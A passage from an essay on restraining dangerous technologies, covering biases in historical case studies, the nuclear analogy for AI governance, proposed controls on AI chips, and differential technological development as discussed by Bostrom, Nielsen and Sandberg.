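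The historical record is biased in other ways. Weapons that states built tend to be better known than those they decided against, and Maas adds that people later assume the abandoned ones would never have worked. Famous cases therefore make restraint look rarer than it was. People also forget false alarms, which makes warnings look more reliable than they were. Knowing the outcome also makes it easy to call a decision wise when it was only lucky.

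A pattern that held in all eight cases would still be weak evidence. Even if the eight had been picked at random, the pattern could fail in up to 31 per cent of similar cases, according to the formula behind the rule of three (at 95 per cent confidence).

### What an analogy can teach

Historical comparisons can still be useful for purposes other than prediction. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the nuclear analogy point out that AI has many peaceful uses, that private companies lead its development, and that software is much harder to detect than uranium. Hatz replies that an analogy can also be useful for the differences it reveals.

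Nuclear inspectors can track uranium, but nobody can track software in the same way, so researchers have proposed controls on computer chips instead. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a scheme that would put all large clusters of AI chips in monitored data centres, track chip production and restrict research that could undermine the controls. The scheme is meant to ensure that governments could still restrain AI if they came to think further development too dangerous. Tracking chips is an imperfect substitute for tracking uranium, because chips give off no radiation and a stolen AI model can run on other people's chips.

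Hatz finds two further uses for the analogy. It provides concepts such as "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rivals deter each other from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to attack the computing facilities this would require. It also makes radical proposals easier to discuss, since American officials once seriously considered giving up their country's nuclear monopoly.

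Hatz is right that a mismatch can be instructive, but if similarities and differences both count as lessons, almost nothing could show that the analogy is a bad one. The analogy is better used as a source of ideas to test against what people know about AI. Hatz also observes that as AI has advanced, researchers have moved from studying the 1940s to studying later arms control, so the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can study it.

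### Building the protection first

If restriction mainly delays a technology, the results depend on what people do with the extra time. Under differential technological development, they would use it to get protective technologies ready first. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. The approach could work even if the completion conjecture is true, because people could still change the order in which they build things. Sandberg suggests that if vaccines had come before long sea voyages, the New World might have escaped its worst epidemics.

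Some protective technologies modify the dangerous one, like the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear warhead. Others limit the damage, as seat belts do, or replace the dangerous technology, as new refrigerants replaced CFCs.

Speeding up protection requires less agreement than a ban, because a single funder can pay for a vaccine, whereas a ban can fail if one laboratory defies it. If ten funders each have an independent 20 per cent chance of supporting a good project, the chance that at least one will do so is 89 per cent. The same mathematics underlies the unilateralist's curse, but here it makes a good outcome more likely.

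The main difficulty is that protective and dangerous uses often rest on the same knowledge. A missile shield could protect a country's cities, but it could also make that country more willing to strike first. An AI model that finds flaws in software can help the owner repair them or a thief exploit them. Even a vaccine could help an attacker protect his own side before spreading a disease.

Experts can also misjudge what a technology will be used for. In the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his research on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers later used it to develop a stealth bomber. In 2002 Bostrom classed superintelligence as a technology worth promoting, partly because it could help defend against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would agree today, and wonders how much such judgements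 depend on which danger is getting the most attention.

Sandberg expects the approach to work best when a protective technology acts directly on the danger and has few other effects. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers fits this description. Substitutes for CFCs also acted directly on the danger, but the main ones are powerful greenhouse gases. General-purpose AI has too many other effects to qualify, though some narrower safety tools might. No foreseeable medicine could protect every species at risk from mirror bacteria, so protection would have to come mainly from restriction.

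Bostrom's definition of differential development includes slowing dangerous technologies, so the approach is only partly an alternative to restriction. Nielsen thinks Bostrom's original paper was too dismissive of imperfect bans, and compares them to door locks, which are worth having even though they will not stop a determined burglar. He also wants independent evaluators to check regularly whether work funded as protective is still protective.
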